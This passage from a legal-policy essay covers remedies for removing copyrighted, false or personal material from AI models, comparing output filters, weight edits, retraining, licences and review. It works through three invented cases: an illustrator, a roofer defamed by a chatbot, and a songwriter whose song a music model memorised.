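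The weakness is that the material stays in the weights, perhaps for years. A provider might never retrain that model, or might keep selling the old version alongside the new one. The order should therefore set dates for the exclusion and for the old model's withdrawal. It should also describe the content to block, not just give a name. This kind of order achieves very little for weights that anyone can download.

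#### A grace period

Delaying removal gives the provider time to compare methods instead of rushing to use the harshest one, and gives users time to finish their projects. But the requester is still harmed during the delay, and a company that replaces its models every few months could keep an unlawful model on sale for its whole commercial life.

A court can reduce that risk by requiring a filter from the first day and setting the period according to the harm. Six months might be tolerable for a painting that takes hundreds of attempts to extract. If a home address appears on the first attempt, a regulator may instead prefer to ban the feature that reveals it until the provider has fixed the problem.

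#### A limit on damage to neighbours

An order could state, for example, that the model's accuracy for each artist on an agreed list may not fall more than 10 per cent below the original model's, and that no more than one in a hundred indirect prompts may return the painting. The provider could choose any method that meets both limits. Users would have a standard to rely on, and the judge wouldn't need to understand technical details such as cross-attention layers.

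The provider may find that no method meets both limits, so the order has to specify in advance which one can be relaxed. For the blogger's treatment, the limit on leakage should stay fixed, and the provider should retrain if editing does too much damage. For a painting that is hard to extract, the court could protect the neighbours and accept a filter. Somebody other than the provider should also approve the list, or it will contain only artists whom the edit doesn't affect.

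A numerical limit also clarifies whether the court requires a result or an effort. Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to look for reasonable best efforts, and not to impose massive fines if a model still produces something close to the removed material. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that the EDPB's draft in substance requires a good record of diligence, and that the EDPB should say so, because the type of standard determines what an authority can punish and what a claimant must prove. An order for "removal" that doesn't specify the type of standard will probably lead to a second dispute.

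#### A payment or licence

A licence keeps the model as it is and gives the owner an income, but the court has to decide what the licence covers. Permission to keep the painting in the weights needn't include permission to show copies to users, so the order can require both a fee and a filter. A fee for each year of use is fairer than a single payment if nobody knows how long the model will stay on sale.

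Wilf-Townsend points out that a private claimant who wins a deletion order can accept money not to enforce it. A regulator can't easily do that, because it would appear to be selling permission to break the law and it doesn't know what the victims would accept. A regulator should therefore be more careful than a court before ordering something valuable destroyed.

The order can also compensate bystanders by letting subscribers leave early with a refund if an edit makes a paid service clearly worse. That helps someone who pays monthly but does little for a designer who has built a business around the model.

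#### Notice and a complaint route for bystanders

The illustrators can't object to a change they don't know about. The provider could notify them that a legal removal may affect harbour scenes in the new version, and give an address where they can send examples. It would run each reported prompt on the new model and compare the result with pictures saved from the old one. If the old model did clearly better, the provider would add the prompt to its tests for the next version.

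Complaints would reveal damage that no tester thought to look for, but many would come from users whose results got worse for other reasons. A notice can also hurt the requester by drawing attention to what she wants forgotten. The edit itself can also expose her. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane explain in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) that removing a record too thoroughly can reveal that it was in the training data. The notice should name the affected topic and never the person. In the blogger's case, even "answers about depression" may be too specific if the provider has announced only one removal, so the provider could publish notices in batches.

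#### Periodic review

A filter that is reasonable today may be cruder than necessary in two years, and small losses from later removals can add up. The EDPB expects developers to follow technical progress to keep their measures up to date. At a yearly review, a developer could replace a filter on a name with one that recognises the harmful statement, or restore the model's ability to produce watercolours by using a less damaging removal method.

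Reviews cost money and can wear down a requester who thought the matter was closed. The order can limit reviews to the method, so that the blogger doesn't have to establish her right again each year. Her right should be reconsidered only if the facts change, for example if she runs for office on her record as a patient.

### Requests made in bad faith

When removing one person's work from a model also damages other people's uses of it, somebody has a reason to request the removal dishonestly. A company that sells watercolour software could encourage painters to demand the removal of their work from a competing image generator, hoping that the edits make it worse at watercolours in general. Marino and colleagues mention fake deletion requests and requests meant to burden a provider with computation. In 2023 Google sued people it accused of filing thousands of false copyright claims against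 their competitors' websites.

Other requesters want to silence criticism. A minister may describe reports of his conviction as personal data, or a clinic may claim copyright in the words of a patient's complaint. Editing the model's weights would suit them better than removing a search result, because the chatbot would still answer fluently and readers wouldn't notice anything missing.

The requester's motive alone shouldn't decide whether the provider grants a request. A painter who dislikes her rivals has the same right over *Harbour at Low Tide* as one who admires them. The provider should check whether the claim is true and whether the requested removal goes further than the right allows. Keeping the removal narrow is also the best protection against abuse. If the software company's painters can have only recognisable copies of their own pictures removed, and the provider has to protect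 the rest of the genre, their requests will do little to help the company.

The law already has some penalties for abusive requests and some defences against them. The GDPR lets a provider refuse requests that it can prove are manifestly unfounded or excessive. American copyright law makes people liable for knowingly false takedown notices, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend people who often send plainly unfounded ones. A provider that doubts a request can start by filtering the model's answers, and edit the weights only after checking who the requester is and who owns the work. If a request would hide criticism of a public figure or a business, the provider should record its reasons and the answers it blocked so that a regulator can inspect them.

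Wilf-Townsend worries that a claimant with a genuine but very small loss can threaten to have a valuable model deleted and settle for far more than the harm. A penalty for lying doesn't prevent this, because the claim is true. A court can weaken the threat by making clear early in the case that it will consider a filter or a fee before deletion.

Providers can act in bad faith too by calling every expensive request an attack. A provider that refuses should tell the requester which statement it disputes or which part of the demand goes too far. She should be able to take that answer to a court or regulator.

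## Three requests worked through from start to finish

The illustrator, roofer and songwriter in these three cases are invented, and so are the numbers of prompts their providers receive. The laws, rulings and published test results are real. All three live in Germany. The providers run the models on their own servers, so users can't switch off an output filter.

### An illustrator who wants her style removed

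Mira Holm draws city rooftops in thin ink lines under flat orange skies. Users of an image generator type her name 500 times a day to get pictures like hers, and she asks the provider to remove her style from the weights. Her lawyer sends 200 of the generated pictures as evidence. Of these, 198 show new rooftops, and two recognisably copy *Evening Chimneys*, a print Holm sells.

Copyright gives her no claim to the 198 new pictures, because anyone may use a style. She can object to copies of *Evening Chimneys* in the output. If the judge follows the Munich court, which treats a memorised work as a copy inside the model, she can also object to the copy in the weights.

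The provider can leave the print out of the next model's training data and filter the current model's output for copies of it. Holm's lawyer replies that the copy would still be in the weights and asks for an edit. Most editing methods start from a name, so the edit would target Holm's whole style and affect other people's pictures.

#### What the edit would cost other users

Every day the model also gives good answers to 10,000 prompts for neighbours of Holm's style, such as other ink illustrators or rooftops at dusk. The provider hasn't tested an edit on its own model yet. As a stand-in, it borrows the averages that Wang and colleagues measured for five objects. UCE scored 80.6 per cent on removal and preserved 88.6 per cent of neighbours, which gives:

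- neighbour prompts spoiled: 10,000 × (1 − 0.886) = 1,140
- prompts that still return Holm's style: 500 × (1 − 0.806) = 97

| Method | Neighbour prompts spoiled per day | Prompts that still return her style | Extra prompts spoiled for each further picture stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 500 | – |
| UCE | 1,140 | 97 | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2,360 | 29 | 18 |
| STEREO | 8,200 | 1 | 209 |

The last column compares each method with the milder one above it. For example, TRUST stops 68 more pictures than UCE but spoils 1,220 more neighbour prompts, or about 18 for each extra picture stopped.

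If the provider had promised Holm in a contract to remove her style, and would accept spoiling up to five other prompts to stop one picture, it would choose UCE. TRUST spoils far more than five other prompts for each additional picture it stops.

Now suppose that hardly anyone else wants pictures like Holm's, and only 100 neighbour prompts arrive each day. UCE would spoil about 11 of them, TRUST 24 and STEREO 82, while the number of pictures in her style stays the same. For each further picture it stops, TRUST would spoil only 0.18 more prompts, and STEREO 2.1 more. Under its own rule, the provider should now choose STEREO.

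That would still be a mistake, because STEREO preserved only 70.8 per cent of unrelated controls in the same tests. If the service also answers 100,000 unrelated prompts a day, STEREO could spoil about 29,000 of them. TRUST preserved 98.0 per cent of controls and UCE 99.3, a difference well within the variation between targets. TRUST is therefore the better choice when there are few neighbour prompts.

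#### How far to trust these numbers

Neighbour preservation varied more across the five targets for UCE than for TRUST, with standard deviations of 25.1 and 9.1 percentage points. If preservation in Holm's case fell one standard deviation below each method's average, UCE would spoil 3,650 of the 10,000 neighbour prompts and TRUST 3,270. UCE could therefore do more damage than TRUST, even though it does less on average.

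Wang and colleagues ran UCE without a list of concepts to protect. A provider that adds one may do better, but must choose it carefully. In tests on faces, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* found that protecting people closely related to the target gave worse results than protecting random or unrelated people. This also protected the target's own features, so the method removed less of the target.

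Removing a style may also have different effects from removing an object. Wang and colleagues expect a style with many similar styles around it, such as Monet's among the Impressionists, to be hard to remove without affecting them. On the artist benchmark by Amara and colleagues, UCE kept 88 per cent of the original accuracy for similar artists, almost the same as its average for objects. But AdvUnlearn, a hardened method, kept only 40 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for objects. The estimate for UCE may therefore be about right for Holm, while the one for STEREO could be too optimistic.

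#### The order

Holm's claim covers far fewer pictures than the table does. If 1 in 100 pictures made with her name copies *Evening Chimneys*, the model produces five copies a day. UCE would stop about four of them if it worked equally well on copies and on new pictures, but it would also spoil 1,140 neighbour prompts. A filter that compares each picture with that one print should stop most copies without affecting other people's pictures of rooftops.

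A reasonable order would therefore:

1. dismiss the claim for removal of the style;
2. give the provider 14 days to start blocking pictures in which *Evening Chimneys* is recognisable, whatever the prompt;
3. require it to leave the print out of the next model's training data and to retire the current model within a year;
4. award Holm damages, calculated as a licence fee, for the time the copy stays in the weights.

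A judge could reasonably refuse to let an unlawful copy stay in the weights for a year. The provider would then have to retrain early, or try an edit aimed at the single print, such as ESD's variant for individual artworks, and test that edit on the neighbours before release. Another judge might decide that the print's appearance in only 1 per cent of pictures is too little evidence that the weights contain a copy, and order only the filter.

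### A roofer who shares his name with 39 other people

A chatbot tells users that Karl Winter, a roofer in Kassel, embezzled money from a youth football club. No such theft took place. The story still appears when web search is off, and Winter can't find it anywhere online, so the model probably made it up. Users ask the chatbot about forty different people named Karl Winter.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have false data about them corrected or erased. CNIL's approach would give his request considerable weight because the chatbot attributes a crime to him. He can also rely on German law against false and damaging statements.

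A May 2026 ruling helps him there. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a Munich court held Google liable after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two local publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than as search results, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Google will appeal, but the reasoning seems to fit a chatbot at least as well, since a chatbot answers in its own sentences.

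The law therefore requires the provider to stop making the false accusation against the roofer. The provider can keep his name, true statements about him and everything about the other 39.

Deleting data won't help, because the story has no source in the training set or in a document store. Further training could make the model less likely to produce the story, but it might also affect answers about other people called Winter and about real thefts from football clubs. That leaves an output filter, which can look for the name or the accusation.

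#### Blocking the name or blocking the claim

Suppose 400 answers a day contain the name Karl Winter, ten about each person with that name. Four of the ten answers about the roofer repeat the accusation. A name filter blocks all 400.

A claim filter uses another model to read those answers and block any that connect the name with embezzlement. Assume it misses 1 false accusation in 20 and wrongly blocks 1 harmless answer in 100.

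| Filter | False accusations that get through | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Name | None | 396 a day, 390 of them about other people |
| Claim | One every five days | About 4 a day |

The name filter harms the roofer too. Six of the ten daily answers about him are harmless, and some of the people asking may want their roof repaired.

The result depends on the error rates, so the judge should ask the provider to measure them. If the claim filter missed half the accusations, two a day would get through, and it would be hard to call that an adequate remedy.

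The claim filter should block the accusation even when an answer doesn't mention Kassel or roofing to show which Karl Winter it means. A user may ask only, "Has Karl Winter ever been in trouble with the law?" If the chatbot replies that Karl Winter stole from a football club, readers will apply the claim to whichever Karl Winter they know, so blocking it also protects the other 39.

This creates a problem if one of them did embezzle money. Suppose a court in Bremen convicted an accountant called Karl Winter, and newspapers covered the trial. The filter should allow an answer about the conviction if the chatbot has found a report of it and includes details that identify the accountant. Those details also help the roofer, because readers can see that the report is about somebody else.

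#### The order

The roofer's interest outweighs that of someone who loses one answer, since he can lose a customer or a friend over a single false accusation. But the judge doesn't have to choose between him and the other 39, because the claim filter protects him almost as well as the name filter. The order could give the provider a week to install the claim filter and allow a name filter until then. During that week, the other 39 would lose about 2,700 answers in total.

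The order should also require the provider to:

- tell users when a legal filter has blocked an answer, and let them report mistakes;
- run an agreed set of test prompts every month and send the roofer the results;
- run the same prompts on each new model before release, with the filter switched off, and try to correct the falsehood if it's still there.

If a false accusation still gets through, the roofer may claim that the provider has broken the order. German courts can fine a company for breaching an injunction only if it was at fault, so a provider that has kept to agreed error limits should have a good defence. It shouldn't expect the protection given to hosts, which can wait for a complaint before acting. The Munich court also refused Google that protection, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*.

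A judge might keep the name filter for longer if the false claim were that the roofer had abused children, because repeating it even once could put him in danger. A judge might also agree with noyb's argument in the Holmen case that hiding a falsehood doesn't correct it, and order a change to the weights. The provider should then have to test the new version with questions about the other 39 people before releasing it, because correcting the answers about the roofer could make the answers about several of them less accurate.

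### A songwriter whose song a music model has memorised

Lena Brandt wrote "Night Ferry", a piano ballad about her brother's death. When users of a music generator paste in the lyrics and ask for a ballad, some of the recordings have her melody. German users make 50,000 recordings a day with the generator, and "Night Ferry" is recognisable in 20 of them. The provider offers to license the song, but she doesn't want it in the model at any price.

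If the judge follows *GEMA v Suno*, the provider must stop storing the song in the model in Germany, offering a model there that contains it, and returning recognisable versions of it. Other sad piano ballads can stay in the model, as can other songs about ferries or dead brothers.

The provider may argue that Brandt should accept the licence. The Munich judges rejected a similar argument when they applied American law to Suno's training. According to the full judgment, LG München I (2026), a rightsholder doesn't have to accept a possible licence just because its price can be calculated, since a licence normally also sets how long, where and how others may use the work. But GEMA's willingness to grant a licence also counted against Suno, and Brandt can't offer the provider that option.

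The provider may also say that nobody can train a music model without some memorisation, but that wouldn't help it under the Munich ruling. PPC Land quotes the judges' view that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception for text and data mining doesn't cover training on protected works.

#### An output filter or withdrawal

A filter for a melody is harder to build than one for a name. It has to compare the tunes and not just the sound, since a change of key or instrument didn't help Suno. Blocking the lyrics in prompts would help, but it would miss the melody set to other words.

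A filter that checks only finished recordings might also act too late. According to LG München I, Suno's users can start listening while the generator is still making the recording. If Brandt's provider works the same way, it would have to check each recording in short sections or delay playback, which would slightly inconvenience every user.

Assume the filter catches 19 of the 20 infringing recordings and wrongly blocks 1 in 10,000 of the others.

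| Measure | Infringing recordings left per day in Germany | Lawful recordings lost per day in Germany | Is the song still in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Withdrawal from Germany | 0 | 49,980 | Yes, on servers elsewhere |
| New model trained without the song | Probably 0 | Few | Probably not |

Withdrawal stops one more infringing recording a day than the filter does, but it also deprives German users of 49,975 lawful ones. If the judge looked only at the output, the filter would clearly be better. But under the Munich ruling the copy in the weights is itself unlawful, so the filter can't fully satisfy Brandt's claim.

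A new model would meet both concerns if the provider removed every version of the song from its training data. Brandt's recording may be easy to find, but fans' cover versions and concert videos contain the same melody. The provider should search for the tune as well as the title, and test the new model by entering the lyrics a few hundred times.

#### The order

The fairest solution is probably to filter now and replace the model later. The provider would have 14 days to start filtering and nine months to replace the model. If the new model wasn't ready by then, the provider would have to withdraw the old one from Germany. It would pay Brandt damages for those nine months, and the order would state that the payment isn't a licence.

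This is more lenient than the *Suno* judgment, whose orders give the company no grace period. The provider's request for more time would be stronger if Brandt asked for the copy's destruction, because the German clause on third parties covers destruction but not an ordinary injunction.

She may also face a delay. A songwriter might not be able to afford the kind of security that GEMA needed to enforce its orders before an appeal, and the model could then stay unchanged until a higher court decides. The filter would limit the harm in the meantime if the provider has already installed it.

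A judge could reasonably refuse the nine months if the provider had bypassed technical protection to copy the song, as Suno did, or if German users could easily switch to a licensed generator of similar quality. The argument for leniency is stronger if the melody appears only once in thousands of attempts. In that case, a judge who applied the functional test that Lemley and Cooper describe might find no copy in the weights and order only the filter.
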